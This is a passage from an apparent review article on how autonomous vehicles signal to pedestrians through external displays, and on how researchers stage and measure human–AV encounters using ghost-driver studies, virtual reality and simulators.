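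The group tested versions of the light strip on a remote-controlled toy car inside the laboratory. In one test, they laid out a mock intersection and asked colleagues to cross normally, linger at the edge or jaywalk. In the other, they gave no instructions and watched how people reacted to coming across the car. They wanted to know which light patterns people understood most easily and which provoked unintended reactions. The tests also introduced the group's work to employees elsewhere in the building, many of whom had barely heard of it.

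Negotiating would have required the AV to watch people continuously and change its behaviour in real time, which was far beyond what Nissan's system could do. The strip instead became a display of what the car intended, hence the name Intention Indicator. The couple at the four-way stop could have learned from it that the AV was yielding, but their wave would not have changed the signal.

On the IDS, Nissan's 2015 concept car, the strip was blue and ran along the front and sides. The designers added a system to let pedestrians and cyclists know the car had detected them, and a text display to reinforce the message. Nissan judged research by what ended up in physical cars, so putting the strip on the IDS raised the group's standing considerably.

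Vinkhuyzen and Cefkin were more cautious about the strip than their colleagues were. They pointed out that American rules banned coloured signalling lights on the front of a vehicle to avoid confusion with emergency vehicles. They were also unsure whether the strip would add anything useful to what people could already tell from the car's movement.

Cefkin and colleagues later tested a light strip on a busy city street, in a 2019 study that de Winter and Dodou describe. In interviews afterwards, participants said they had not noticed it. Most still liked the idea and said they would pay more attention if they were used to it.

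The loss of negotiation still bothers people who try newer designs. In *Designing for Projection-based Communication between Autonomous Vehicles and Pedestrians* (2024), one participant stepped forward to show she wanted to cross and could not understand why the car's signal did not turn green. Two others complained that there was "no negotiation". The study recommends that an AV recognise such gestures and visibly acknowledge them, which is close to what the Nissan group first intended.

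### Choosing the message

Schieben and colleagues (2019), whose scheme de Winter and Dodou summarise, list four things an AV could communicate:

1. Whether it is driving itself or a person is driving.
2. What it is doing or about to do.
3. What it has perceived around it.
4. How it can cooperate with others.

The Intention Indicator belongs to the second group. In an example of the fourth group from International Organization for Standardization (ISO) guidance, an AV at a crosswalk warns the car behind it about pedestrians that car's driver cannot see.

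A car can restore a little of the exchange that Nissan gave up by telling pedestrians that it has seen them. Epke and colleagues (2021) had participants gesture at a simulated AV, which responded with the words "I SEE YOU". According to de Winter and Dodou, people could then stop gesturing sooner, because they knew the car had understood. But the message doesn't tell pedestrians whether the car will let them go first.

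Designers also have to choose whether a car's sign states what the car is doing ("STOPPING") or tells the pedestrian what to do ("OK TO CROSS"). Text instructions such as "WALK" are fairly unambiguous, and people process them quickly. *Social Interaction-Aware Dynamical Models and Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles* cites evidence that "OK TO CROSS" influenced pedestrians more than "STOPPING" did.

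That pull also worries human factors experts, because an AV can control whether it stops but not whether a human-driven car in the next lane does. De Winter and Dodou mention the counter-argument that an instruction is safe if the AV has established that crossing is safe, much as with a pedestrian traffic light. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a traffic light that shows "walk" to pedestrians also shows red to the drivers they are about to walk in front of, while an AV has no control over other drivers.

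People may also resent being told what to do. "I feel like the car was commanding me," said one participant in *Designing for Projection-based Communication between Autonomous Vehicles and Pedestrians*.

When a car displays "GO", an arrow or a red lamp, people have trouble telling whether the message describes the car's plans or gives them an order. A red lamp could mean that the car is stopping or that the pedestrian should stop.

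### Light, text, sound or projection

Tran, Dey and Tomitsch (2026), in *Rethinking External Communication of Autonomous Vehicles*, reviewed 620 publications on eHMIs and counted the kinds of signal studied. Light was the most common with 163, followed by displays with 153. Human-like features such as animated eyes had 47, sound had 44 and projection onto the road had 37.

Light signals are simple to build and don't require reading. But a pulsing strip has no obvious meaning, so people have to be taught it or learn it from experience. *Directional Light-based External Human-Machine Interface with Onboarding* (2026) tested a light signal in virtual reality with 30 participants, half of whom saw a short training video. The light helped people start crossing sooner, and those who had seen the video benefited more at first. Their sense of safety and their trust also improved immediately, while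 the others needed repeated encounters. These results are encouraging for cities where people meet the same robotaxis every day, but less so for first-time visitors.

Colour causes trouble of its own. Researchers often recommend cyan because it does not already mean stop or go, but some shades look green.

People who can read the language need no training to understand text, but they have to look straight at it to read it as a car approaches. Sound reaches people who are looking elsewhere, but traffic noise masks it, and it would become confusing if many cars used it at once. Projection puts the message on the road, where it can mark a path or a crossing place. Like other visual signals, it works less well in bad weather and poor light.

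### When several people can see the signal

Most eHMI experiments have involved one pedestrian and one AV. At a real crossroads, a pedestrian waiting to cross might be near a cyclist, with a second AV approaching from the other side. If the first AV displays "OK TO CROSS" for the pedestrian, the cyclist can read it too and may ride into the path of the second AV.

Stating what the car is doing reduces this problem but does not remove it. "STOPPING" is true for everyone who reads it, but it doesn't specify where the car will stop or for whom. In the experiment by Lee and colleagues, a car slowing for the red light could have truthfully displayed "STOPPING" and still passed the pedestrian at about 17 mph.

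Some designers try to aim the signal at one person. In *Learning a Simple Directional eHMI*, the car has a strip of light on the windscreen, and the lit segment shifts with the pedestrian's position. This might distinguish between people on opposite pavements, but two people standing together would see much the same thing. Personal messages through phones or augmented-reality glasses would solve that problem only for people carrying a device that is switched on.

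Projecting a line on the road where the car will stop seems better in principle, because everyone could read it the same way and see which side of it they were on. But the line would have to be visible in daylight, and several AVs at one junction could cover the road in lines.

In 2017, Risto and colleagues doubted that added lights and text alone could coordinate several people at a busy intersection. Researchers have been slow to take up the point. Tran and colleagues found 43 studies of encounters with more than one pedestrian or vehicle, none from before 2019.

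### From 620 publications to a few lamps

Tran and colleagues searched four databases in July 2025 and found 1,961 distinct records. They kept 512, then added 108 from the reference lists of earlier reviews. The first author coded every publication by hand for features such as the signal's type, message and intended audience, the setting and the vehicle. The author used an AI tool only to flag possible omissions.

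Of the 620 publications, 563 were mainly about eHMIs and the rest mentioned them in passing. Research increased sharply in 2018, and roughly 90 to 100 publications appeared each year from 2019 to 2024. Pedestrians appeared in 424 publications, drivers in 73 and cyclists in 51. Only 10 studies took place where AVs were already operating or on trial on public roads.

Tran and colleagues compared the conclusions of 55 earlier reviews. They could not combine the results into an overall estimate of how well eHMIs work, because researchers had measured things too differently. The reviews broadly agree that pedestrians and AVs need some way to communicate, and that signals should be simple and show what the car is doing rather than give instructions. They disagree about whether the car's movement is enough on its own and about which kind of signal works best.

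Reviews often draw on the same studies, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than agreement among experiments. The reviews also tend to oppose instructions from the car, even though participants sometimes preferred to receive them, because reviewers worried about what would happen when several people were present.

Tran and colleagues then compared research with what companies had built and what regulators allowed. They describe the result as a funnel.

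| Stage | What they found |
| --- | --- |
| Research | Nine families of design, from light strips and artificial eyes to mechanical arms |
| Carmakers' concepts | 29 for passenger cars, including a smiling grille, projected crosswalks and a laser that spelled "Stop!" |
| Deployments | 10 for passenger cars, mostly simple lights, symbols and sounds |
| Rules and standards | Mainly lamps for automated mode, plus limits on colour, position and projection |

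In 2020 Waymo introduced a roof dome of LEDs that showed an identifier so riders could find their car. By 2023 the dome could also show yellow and green symbols, for example to warn that a pedestrian was crossing or that somebody was getting in or out. It could also warn cyclists that a door was about to open. Waymo also added spoken or other audible alerts for emergency crews, and a high-pitched melody to help riders with low vision find the right car.

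These uses are less ambitious than negotiating who goes first, and several give people information that the car's movement cannot, such as whose taxi it is or which door will open. By 2025, no widely used external display had been publicly documented for Baidu Apollo or Pony.ai in China, and their cars relied mostly on movement. Two earlier companies, Navya and Drive.ai, tried text, symbols and emoji.

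Mercedes-Benz won approval for turquoise marker lamps that show when its automated driving system is on. A police officer who sees someone behind the wheel looking at a phone could use the lamps to check whether the system is on. They don't indicate whether the car is about to yield, so a pedestrian still has to judge that from its movement.

Many of the limits on how an autonomous vehicle can signal come from lighting rules written for ordinary vehicles. The US standard FMVSS 108 and its Canadian equivalent restrict the colours, positions, brightness and flashing patterns of exterior lamps. United Nations Regulation No. 149 allows vehicles to project only white symbols onto the road, which rules out projecting a green crosswalk.

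Rules specific to AVs were still rare in 2025. Singapore was the only country in the review with such a rule in force, requiring distinctive lighting to show that a vehicle was in automated mode. China had drafted a standard for similar lamps. In the United States, the engineering body SAE had published a non-binding recommended practice. ISO had issued guidance on how AVs should communicate visually, but de Winter and Dodou found the 2018 version vague about what a signal should look like.

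Tran and colleagues see the narrowing of signal designs as convergence, with practical and safety requirements filtering out the weaker ideas. That is partly right, since a lamp has to survive rain and car washes, but the remaining signals are not necessarily the ones that helped pedestrians most in experiments. Companies kept the signals that were robust and legal. The lighting rules mostly exist to prevent confusion with brake lights, turn signals and ambulances, and they do not settle whether a yielding signal would be worth having.

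### The dispute over whether AVs need external signals

De Winter and Dodou set out three arguments against eHMIs and five in favour. One argument against them is that people crossing the road already mostly watch the car, and often cannot see the driver's face because of glare, darkness or sunglasses. *The Case for Implicit External Human-Machine Interfaces for Autonomous Vehicles* reports that when people in everyday traffic met a car that seemed to have no driver, some were surprised and some did not notice, but all of them crossed in front of it without any special signal.

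That is good evidence that routine crossings can work without an eHMI. The two sides differ mainly over ambiguous encounters. De Winter and Dodou cite an experiment by Onkhar and colleagues (2022), in which eye contact from the driver made no difference while a car was far away, but made people noticeably more willing to cross once it was slowing or waiting. At that point the car may be yielding, but people can't be sure.

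Human drivers also signal with their hands. *Analysis of Driver and Pedestrian Gesture Use in the Boston Area* (Şahin İppoliti, Weibert and colleagues, 2025) found that drivers gestured to settle the right of way efficiently, while pedestrians gestured to say thank you. An AV without a driver has no one to make the first kind of gesture and will not respond to the second unless its software recognises it.

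Another argument for eHMIs is that they let an AV announce a decision before acting on it. De Clercq and colleagues (2019) asked 28 people in virtual reality to hold down a button whenever they felt safe to cross. The car always began braking 35 metres away. The signal changed to "yielding" at 50, 35 or 20 metres, and it helped most at 50, before the car had slowed. De Winter and Dodou call this "superhuman performance", since human drivers have no good way to tell a pedestrian that they are about to brake.

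The early stop in the table above achieves something similar by braking sooner, but it adds a delay of several seconds that a light avoids. However, a pedestrian who sees the light before the car slows has to trust it, because she can't yet check it against the car's movement.

Kaleefathullah and colleagues tested the consequences of that trust. Their participants met a series of virtual AVs whose light strips correctly signalled that they would stop. At the nineteenth encounter, the strip came on but the car kept going. Many people stepped into the road, and about 30% collided with the car, according to Lee and colleagues. The same could happen on a street if an AV signals for one pedestrian and fails to detect another closer to it.

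Lee and colleagues looked at a less extreme mismatch. In each block of 30 trials, the car yielded in 24 and slowed for the red light in six. Participants encountered the car with no signal, with a slowly pulsing cyan light band, and with flashing headlights. British drivers commonly flash their headlights to give way, although this is not an approved use under the official rules. Nobody explained either signal to the participants. When a signal was used, it came on whenever the car began to brake, including when the car was braking only for the red light.

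The researchers compared how often people crossed during the ambiguous part of the approach, when the car was between 39 and 6 metres away:

| Signal | Car yielding | Car slowing for the red light |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 21% | 11% |
| Pulsing light band | 21% | 7% |
| Flashing headlights | 34% | 17% |

The flashing headlights made people more willing to cross in both situations and led to more collisions than the light band did. People already knew what flashing headlights meant and acted on it, while the unfamiliar band did not increase crossing. Familiarity therefore makes a signal effective but also makes a wrong signal more dangerous. Over the trials, though, participants became more cautious and stopped relying on the signal alone.

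Part of the danger arose because the experiment tied the signal to the brakes. A real AV's software can distinguish slowing for a pedestrian from slowing for a red light, so the car could flash only for the pedestrian. That would prevent the mistake built into the experiment, but the AV could still misperceive the scene, and a bystander could still think the flash was for her. The sample was also small, with all participants aged 20 to 36, and the analysis excluded one participant whom the car had hit in 17 of 18 red-light trials.

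Supporters of eHMIs can also cite people's stated preferences. In De Clercq's experiment, 23 of the 28 participants ranked having no signal last. After people met an automated shuttle in mixed traffic, 17 told Forke and colleagues (2021) that its external signals were necessary, eight said they were helpful and five said they were unnecessary. However, Cefkin's participants liked the idea of a light strip they had failed to notice, so liking a signal is poor evidence that people use it. The case for eHMIs also looks stronger in virtual reality than on the street, where people have more to look at.

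Crash data offer some support for both sides. Habibovic and Davidsson (2012) examined 56 crashes at European intersections that involved pedestrians or cyclists. In 36 of them, the pedestrian or cyclist had seen the vehicle but misjudged the situation, for instance by assuming that the driver had seen them. De Winter and Dodou take this as a sign that a vehicle's movement alone can mislead people. An AV that showed whom it had detected might have prevented some of these crashes, but only if people noticed when the confirmation was missing. De Winter and Dodou acknowledge that an AV could also prevent many such crashes by detecting people reliably and slowing down.

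The experiments give more support to a light or symbol that confirms braking pedestrians can already see than to one that prompts them to step out before the car has slowed. An AV that lights up only after it has begun to slow for someone loses much of the time saving De Clercq found, but the pedestrian can compare the signal with the car's braking.

Tran and colleagues think the dispute should be about when a signal helps, for whom and in what form. They compare it with the twentieth-century argument over audible signals at pedestrian crossings. Many people thought the ordinary lights were enough, and even the main American organisations of blind people disagreed about whether the sounds were needed. Engineers eventually began asking which crossings should have them. A light strip doesn't help a blind pedestrian at a four-way stop, who may also be unable to hear that a quiet electric car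 has braked early. A sound could be her main signal instead of an extra one, yet fewer than a tenth of the publications on eHMIs deal with sound.

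## Staging encounters between people and AVs before release

To find out before release how people will respond to an AV, a development team usually has to fake the street, the car, its driver or the people it meets, and the choice affects what the team can learn. Many of the experiments on external signals took place in virtual reality, where the car could not injure participants.

| Set-up | Who controls the AV | What the participant believes | What researchers usually record |
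| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simulated road users | The AV's software | There is no participant | Paths, delays, collisions |
| Wizard-of-Oz study | A hidden person | The car drives itself | Video, interviews |
| Reverse Wizard-of-Oz study | A program | A person is driving | Paths, questionnaires |
| Virtual reality | Usually a script | The car is a simulated AV | Head and eye movements, decision times |
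| Coupled simulator | Another participant, or the AV's software | Usually that another person is driving | Both parties' movements |
| Field test with a real AV | The AV's software, with a person ready to stop it | The car drives itself, which is true | Both parties' movements, video |

### Simulated road users

A team can start without participants by letting the AV's software drive among simulated road users. Some simulated road users follow recorded movements and do not react to the AV, so they can show whether it copes with realistic movement but not whether it can negotiate with other road users.

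In some simulations, other road users follow a model and react to the AV. Engineers can run these tests thousands of times and measure every delay, but real drivers might not cooperate as the simulated ones do. Scarì, Siebinga and Zgonnikov point out in *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (2025) that the simple driver models common in this research are known to misrepresent how people behave. Engineers also can't learn from a simulated driver whether the AV's behavior was confusing.

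### The ghost driver

In a Wizard-of-Oz study, a hidden person drives a vehicle that participants believe drives itself. Rothenbücher, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Ghost Driver*, did this at Stanford by disguising the driver as a car seat. At the time, California required a human operator in the driver's seat of any self-driving test car, so the researchers could not leave the seat empty. The costume was a wire mesh and papier-mâché frame under a seat cover, with see-through black fabric around the driver's head. He wore black gloves and steered with the bottom of the wheel. The car had a prop lidar on its roof and stickers that read "Stanford Autonomous Car".

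The driver first practised the route without the costume, then got used to the costume in a quiet waiting area, and finally drove the route in it with no pedestrians around. During the study, a coordinator radioed him each pedestrian's direction, speed and distance so that the car and the pedestrian would reach the crossing at the same time.

The team worked at a car park exit that crosses a pavement, where pedestrians have the right of way, and at a traffic circle popular with cyclists. On the first day the driver was cautious. On the second, to imitate an AV with unreliable pedestrian detection, he approached faster, stopped later, and briefly started moving again just as the pedestrian was about to cross.

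Four cameras recorded 67 people encountering the car, and the team interviewed 30 of them. The interviewers began with open questions and asked about the driver only at the end, to avoid suggesting the answer. Twenty-four of the 30 had noticed that nobody seemed to be driving, and 26 thought the car drove itself.

Most people crossed normally. Only two of the 67 clearly tried to avoid walking in front of the car, both on the second day, and both looked for a driver. Others hesitated when the car restarted. One interviewee said they would have had "a really negative reaction" to a person who drove like that, but were more forgiving because the car was autonomous.

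Rothenbücher and colleagues concluded that designers may not need special signals for most pedestrians. The evidence is limited because the study took place on a Silicon Valley campus, the car was a novelty, and people chose whether to stop for an interview. *On-Road and Online Studies to Investigate Beliefs and Behaviors* (2020) describes a hidden-driver study with 130 pedestrians in the Netherlands, who did change their behaviour around the car.

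The Stanford team also had to decide for themselves how an AV would drive. They knew of no industry standard to copy, so they trained the human driver to accelerate in a way that was safe but would attract attention. The study therefore shows how people respond to a driver's seat that looks empty, but not how they would respond to any particular driving software.

Researchers have a practical reason to deceive people, because announcing a test can distort its results. According to The Drive's *How Cornell Disguised Drivers to Gauge the Public's Reaction to Autonomous Vehicles*, a Cornell Tech team found that this happened because people then expected something special. Deception also raises a problem of consent. Researchers at Stanford filmed people first, then explained the study to those who stopped, and showed footage publicly only with permission.

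Carmakers have used the method too. Vice reported that disguised drivers working for Ford and the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute covered about 1,800 miles in a van to test light signals. A television reporter who knocked on the van's window saw only the driver's hands and legs.

### A hidden driver and three displays

In *On face value*, Large, Harvey and colleagues (2025) used a ghost driver at the University of Nottingham to compare three eHMIs against having no display. One showed a face, one showed a picture of a car with the words "giving way", and one had only a moving light. The car gave way to everyone, and a second researcher, who sat in the back as if a passenger, switched the messages by hand.

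Large and colleagues analysed video of 520 pedestrians and received 64 survey responses. Of the 43 respondents who had been waiting to cross, only 17 had noticed the car's display before deciding, and 10 said it had influenced them. People liked the face display most, but took 8.5 seconds to cross in front of it, compared with 7.6 seconds when the car had no display. The researchers attribute the delay to curiosity, which seems plausible, since some people stopped to take photographs.

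The disguise was less convincing than the headline figure suggests. The researchers report that over 80% of respondents did not believe somebody was driving the car manually, but that figure combines 33 who thought it was driving itself with 20 who weren't sure. Some students had walked up to the car and seen the driver's arms. Some of the 47 thank-you gestures on the video may therefore have been meant for a driver people assumed was there.

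The researchers also had less control on the street than they would have had in a laboratory. They showed each display for about the same length of time, but 276 pedestrians encountered the face and only 71 encountered the picture of a car. Three of the four crossing points were zebra crossings, where pedestrians hardly needed a display to know that the car should stop.

### The reverse deception

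In a reverse Wizard-of-Oz study, participants think a person is driving a car that a program controls. Scarì and colleagues used a version of this method in a merging experiment at Delft. They told ten pairs of drivers in a coupled simulator that they would meet only each other, but an interaction-aware controller drove the other car in half of the trials. The AVs had their own colours, which helped 13 of the 20 participants notice that some cars drove differently.

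This deception helps a team separate the effect of the driving from the effect of knowing that a machine is driving. The Stanford interviewee forgave an AV for a restart that would have been annoying from a person. The researchers might have heard more complaints about it if the car had seemed to have a human driver. But people on the road can often recognise a robotaxi by its sensors, so a team also needs to know how they behave when they aren't deceived.

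### Virtual reality and coupled simulators

Virtual reality lets a pedestrian step in front of a moving car without danger. *A Review of Virtual Reality Studies on Autonomous Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction* (Tran, Parker and Tomitsch, 2024) covers 31 such studies from 2010 to 2020. Researchers valued the method because it was cheap, safe, flexible and realistic enough.

The car usually follows a script. In *Cross-cultural analysis of pedestrian group behaviour influence on crossing decisions* (2024), the car drives straight towards a crosswalk and either brakes moderately, brakes hard or does not yield, while virtual pedestrians nearby behave in different ways. Because every participant sees the same movement, researchers can change one detail and measure its effect. Lee and colleagues used this method to isolate the effect of misleading headlight flashes, which could have killed someone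 if tested on a public road.

But participants know the car can't hurt them. They also aren't in a hurry to get somewhere, and they often have only one car to watch.

A coupled simulator adds a second person who can respond. Siebinga and colleagues linked two drivers to study merging. In *Vehicle-pedestrian interactions at uncontrolled locations*, Uzondu, Kalantari and colleagues linked simulators to study encounters between drivers and pedestrians. A team can record how two people handle a situation, then replace one of them with the AV's software and compare the results.

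The lack of danger can still affect how people drive in these experiments. Drivers in Siebinga and colleagues' study crashed in almost 3% of trials, a rate that would be unacceptable on a real motorway. This was partly because the researchers had set the cars on a collision course, but crashing also had few consequences for the drivers.

### Scripted cars and simulated people

Scarì and colleagues describe a gap between studies of how people respond to AVs, which mostly use scripted cars that cannot react, and research on responsive controllers, which mostly tests them on simulated people.

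*The Halting problem* describes a family who waved a car on. If the car had been scripted, it would have braked in the same way whether or not anyone waved. Researchers could have learned how the family interpreted the braking, but not whether the software could respond to the wave. In a simulation, nobody would have waved unless the model of pedestrians included waving.

Some tests fall between these extremes, but they are often limited. Scarì and colleagues mention a controller that 24 people each encountered only three times, at simulated intersections. *Hacking Nonverbal Communication Between Pedestrians and Vehicles in Virtual Reality* used virtual cars that followed simple rules, such as copying the pedestrian's movements after a slight delay. A ghost driver can respond to anything a pedestrian does, but the responses reflect a person's judgement instead of the software's.

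Researchers have good reason to script the car's movements, because a responsive car behaves differently in every trial, making it harder to tell what caused what. In *Evaluating pedestrian interaction preferences with a game theoretic autonomous vehicle*, Camara, Dickinson and Fox (2021) argue that conventional statistics suit these encounters poorly because each party affects the other, and they use game theory instead. Conventional methods can still work if researchers randomly assign people to different versions of the software, rather than to different movements, and compare the outcomes.

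### A virtual car that responds

Camara and colleagues' study is an exception to the gap, because real people walked in front of a virtual car that responded to them. Trials of driverless minibuses in European cities partly motivated the study. The minibuses stopped for anyone who stepped in front of them, and after a few days some pedestrians started stepping out on purpose, about once every three hours.

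A model called sequential chicken set the virtual car's speed. In it, the car and the pedestrian approach the same point and repeatedly choose whether to keep going or slow down. The table gives invented penalties, in seconds, for their last choice before they meet.

| | Pedestrian keeps going | Pedestrian slows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Car keeps going** | Collision: 100 each | Car 0, pedestrian 1 |
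| **Car slows** | Car 1, pedestrian 0 | They still arrive together: 100 each |

If the car and the pedestrian both slow down, they remain on a collision course, so each wants to do the opposite of the other. When neither has priority and both reason alike, the solution is for each to slow down with probability 99/199, just under half. The model works backwards from this choice to earlier ones. Further away, there is still time for one of them to yield, so each slows down less often. The car usually avoids a collision, but pedestrians can't count on it to give way.

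Camara and colleagues had participants wear a wireless headset and walk in an area of about 6 by 3 metres. The participants were more cautious than those in the group's earlier laboratory experiments, who had treated the encounter as a game to win. The researchers then varied the car's settings to find the driving style people preferred. Most participants did not expect the car to stop in some scenarios, and they crossed in much the same way whether they met an ordinary car or a small delivery vehicle.

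The virtual car could slow down but never stop, because the mathematics requires every encounter to end. So the experiment could not reproduce the long, confusing stops that Brown and colleagues found in YouTube videos.

### The same game with a real vehicle

In *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, Soni and Fox (2026) put the model into a small one-passenger AV. Twenty-seven people each crossed in front of it 20 times. The researchers truthfully told them that the vehicle would change its speed either to let them pass or to try to go first.

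To play the game, the vehicle had to keep heading towards the pedestrian, so the researchers removed pedestrians from the images it used to plan its path. This also disabled the standard protection against collisions. An experimenter on board held down a switch that cut power to the motors when released. The researchers limited the vehicle to 0.2 metres per second, less than half a mile an hour. They told the pedestrians to take small steps and put one foot on every floor tile, to slow them down by a similar proportion.

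Pedestrians went first in 57% of the contested encounters. They became more likely to yield as they got closer, much as the model predicted. In the last metre, however, almost everyone yielded, while the model predicted that about half would. The model fitted best when a collision was assumed to be only as bad for the pedestrian as a three-second delay.

That figure can't describe how much people value avoiding being hit by a car, because the vehicle was very slow, the participants knew somebody could stop it, and the model counted coming uncomfortably close as a collision. The experimenter made three emergency stops, and all three pedestrians later said they had been deliberately testing the person holding the switch. An earlier virtual reality study, *Towards game theoretic AV controllers* (Camara, Dickinson and Merat, 2019), found that people valued avoiding a collision only about eight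 times as much as saving 0.02 seconds.

Developers should not use numbers like these in a car for public roads. The field test is more useful as evidence that the software can track a real person and respond in time. It also shows that researchers can test a responsive AV on people without hitting anyone, though the precautions change how people behave.

### Why virtual reality favours eHMIs

The choice of method may also explain part of the dispute over eHMIs. *External Human–Machine Interfaces for Autonomous Vehicle-to-Pedestrian Communication* (Rouchitsas and Alm, 2019) reviewed five studies with physical prototypes, eight that used screens and seven in virtual reality. The benefits of eHMIs were clearer in virtual reality than with physical prototypes. In one virtual reality study, people decided faster and made fewer mistakes when the car had a display. In a study with a real vehicle,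 a display made no difference to decision times, and most participants said they had relied on the car's distance and speed.

People wearing a headset are more likely to notice the display, since they may have little else to look at. In Nottingham, most of the people waiting to cross did not notice it in time. Virtual reality participants may also see the same signal dozens of times in an hour and learn what it means, while a passer-by sees it once. Rouchitsas and Alm suggest that people in the physical studies were more cautious because of safety concerns and unfamiliarity with both AVs and displays.

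In their review of 620 publications, Tran and colleagues note that virtual reality studies often measure reaction time and accuracy, while studies in real traffic often rely on ratings. Street studies may therefore miss some benefits, because a display could save someone half a second without her noticing.

These comparisons mix different displays, participants and tasks. A fairer test would stage the same encounter with a real car and a virtual copy, as *Behavioural gap assessment of human-vehicle interaction in real and virtual reality-based scenarios* (2024) did. Participants stood with their backs to the road and turned round when the car was about 40 metres away. In both settings, the researchers varied the braking and switched a light signal on or off. For now, a good result in virtual reality is best taken as evidence that people can use a signal once they are looking at it.

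### Choosing a set-up

Suppose a team has designed a new way for an AV to move off at a four-way stop. The team can run thousands of variations of the scene in simulated traffic to see whether the AV gets stuck or forces others to brake hard. To find out whether people understand the movement, the team needs a scripted car in a simulator, so that everyone judges the same movement.

To test whether an AV and another driver can recover when both start moving at the same time, researchers need the actual AV software and a person who can respond to it. The best place for this is a coupled simulator, where two people can drive in the same virtual scene, because the AV's encounters can be compared with those between human drivers. If people dislike meeting the AV, researchers can let the software drive while making people believe a human is driving. This can help show whether they object to the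 AV's driving or to the idea of a driverless car.

A ghost driver is better for learning what passers-by notice when nobody has told them to look, and a team can use one before the software exists. A slow field test can check that the real sensors and software respond to a person in time, but it can't show how people will behave when the car is travelling at 30 mph.

A single session of any of these is also too short to show how people will act once they have learned how the AV behaves. The team has to bring the same people back over several days, or run a supervised trial on the street, to find out whether regular users of a junction will start stepping out in front of the AV, as some pedestrians did with the minibuses.

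## Measuring the quality of an interaction

After staging an encounter, a team still has to judge how well it went. Scarì and colleagues found that researchers who build interaction-aware controllers mostly report figures about the AV itself, such as collisions, speed, acceleration and safety margins. When Sadigh and colleagues tried a controller on eight people, they systematically analysed only whether the person yielded.

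Collision counts and journey times can look good because other people adjusted to the AV. An AV can merge on time and without a collision because the driver next to it braked hard, and cutting in may even shorten its journey. The airport robot that made a mother pull her child along almost at a run would also have recorded no collision.

Adding the distance between the two parties only partly solves this. If a robot and a pedestrian pass a metre apart, the distance is the same whichever of them moved aside. *Spotting the Unfriendly Robot* (2025) tested common measures of speed, smoothness and distance in simulation and concluded that they do not directly capture cooperation. The paper identified no existing measure of how much responsibility each side takes for resolving an encounter.

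### The four domains

Scarì and colleagues collected measures from research on human-robot interaction and sorted them into four domains, ranging roughly from the human driver's experience to the AV's abilities.

| Domain | What a team wants to find out | Measures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interaction effect | How the encounter makes the other driver feel | Trust, perceived safety, physical safety, comfortable distance |
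| Interaction perception | How she interprets the AV's behaviour | Legibility, sociability, ratings of the encounter |
| Interaction effort | How hard she has to work | Situation awareness, workload, smoothness |
| Interaction ability | How well the AV copes | Similarity to human movement, success rate and speed, awareness of people, autonomy, awareness of its own limits |

The boundaries between the domains are loose. For example, smoothness is a property of the AV's movement, but it comes under effort because jerky driving is harder for other people to follow. Scarì and colleagues suggest covering all four domains with whichever measures suit the situation, rather than treating the table as a checklist.

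Many of the definitions come from *Evaluation of Socially-Aware Robot Navigation* (Gao and Huang, 2022), a review of robots that move among pedestrians. Some of these definitions need adapting for cars.

### Perceived safety and comfortable distance

Researchers usually measure perceived safety with a questionnaire. Godspeed, a widely used questionnaire about robots, asks people how anxious or relaxed, agitated or calm, and surprised or unsurprised they felt. Researchers can also ask people whether anything got in their way and whether they could keep to the speed they wanted.

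A questionnaire gives one answer for the whole encounter, although a driver may have felt safe until the last two seconds. Researchers can have her press buttons or move a joystick as she drives to show when her feelings change, but this may distract her. They can measure her heart rate without any input from her, but it can also rise for reasons unrelated to the AV. Scarì and colleagues recommend combining methods.

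Robot researchers often assess comfortable distance using the anthropologist Edward Hall's zones of space around a person. Intimate space extends to 0.45 metres, personal space to 1.2 metres and social space to 3.6 metres. Researchers count how often a robot enters someone's personal space. As Gao and Huang note, Hall mostly studied healthy business people from the north-eastern United States, so the zones may not hold elsewhere. They are also of little use for moving cars, because a two-metre gap that is ample beside a parked vehicle is alarming behind one travelling at 80 km/h. Measuring the gap in seconds makes more sense for cars.

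### Legibility and surprise

Researchers can measure legibility by asking participants during an encounter what the AV will do next and how confident they are. Afterwards, participants can rate on a five-point scale how closely the AV's behavior matched their expectations and how much it surprised them. Questions during the encounter give more detail but interrupt the driving.

There is also a formula, which *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) gives for continuous time. For separate time steps, it becomes:

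legibility = Σ f(t) × P(true intention | movement up to t) ÷ Σ f(t)

P is the probability that an observer assigns to the vehicle's true intention, and f(t) is a weight that is larger for earlier moments. In the invented example below, two AVs both intend to let a driver merge in front of them.

| | 1 s | 2 s | 3 s | 4 s | Legibility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weight f(t) | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | |
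| P(yield) for an AV that slows early | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.72 |
| P(yield) for an AV that slows late | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.57 |

Both AVs' intentions are perfectly clear by the fourth second, but the merging driver has more time to respond to the AV that shows its intention earlier. A team could get the probabilities by stopping a video at each second and asking people what the car is about to do. A computer model of an observer would be cheaper, but the score would depend on how well the model matches real observers.

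Legibility differs from predictability, which is how well a movement matches what people expect when they already know the goal. A robot arm that reaches straight for one of two neighbouring cups moves predictably, but an observer can't tell which one it will pick up. Curving outward early makes the movement less efficient but more legible. With both kinds of movement, people have to be watching. *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (2026) reports that distraction changes the effect of legible movement on people passing a robot in a hallway, so a team that tests only attentive participants may get a misleading score.

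Another approach measures surprise without asking anybody. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) applied four measures of surprise to traffic recorded by Waymo vehicles. One of them, surprisal, has a simple form:

surprisal = −log₂ P(what the road user did)

A movement's surprisal is 1 bit if a prediction model gave it a 1 in 2 chance, and 6 bits if the model gave it a 1 in 64 chance. Researchers can plot surprisal over time and separate sideways surprises, such as a sudden cut-in, from lengthwise ones, such as hard braking. In an interview with Autonomous Vehicle International, Waymo proposed using its surprise models to judge how well people and AVs drive, both during development and on board the vehicle.

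That would work on millions of encounters, far more than a questionnaire could cover. But it uses a model's predictions in place of the reactions of the people involved. A model trained on traffic that included many AVs might rate an AV's odd pause at a stop sign as unsurprising, even though the pause would baffle a driver from out of town.

### Sociability

Sociability is how well a robot follows complex social conventions. Gao and Huang give the example of a robot that moves smoothly into a full lift without first letting anyone out. It bumps into nobody and may not make anyone uncomfortable, but it still breaks a social convention.

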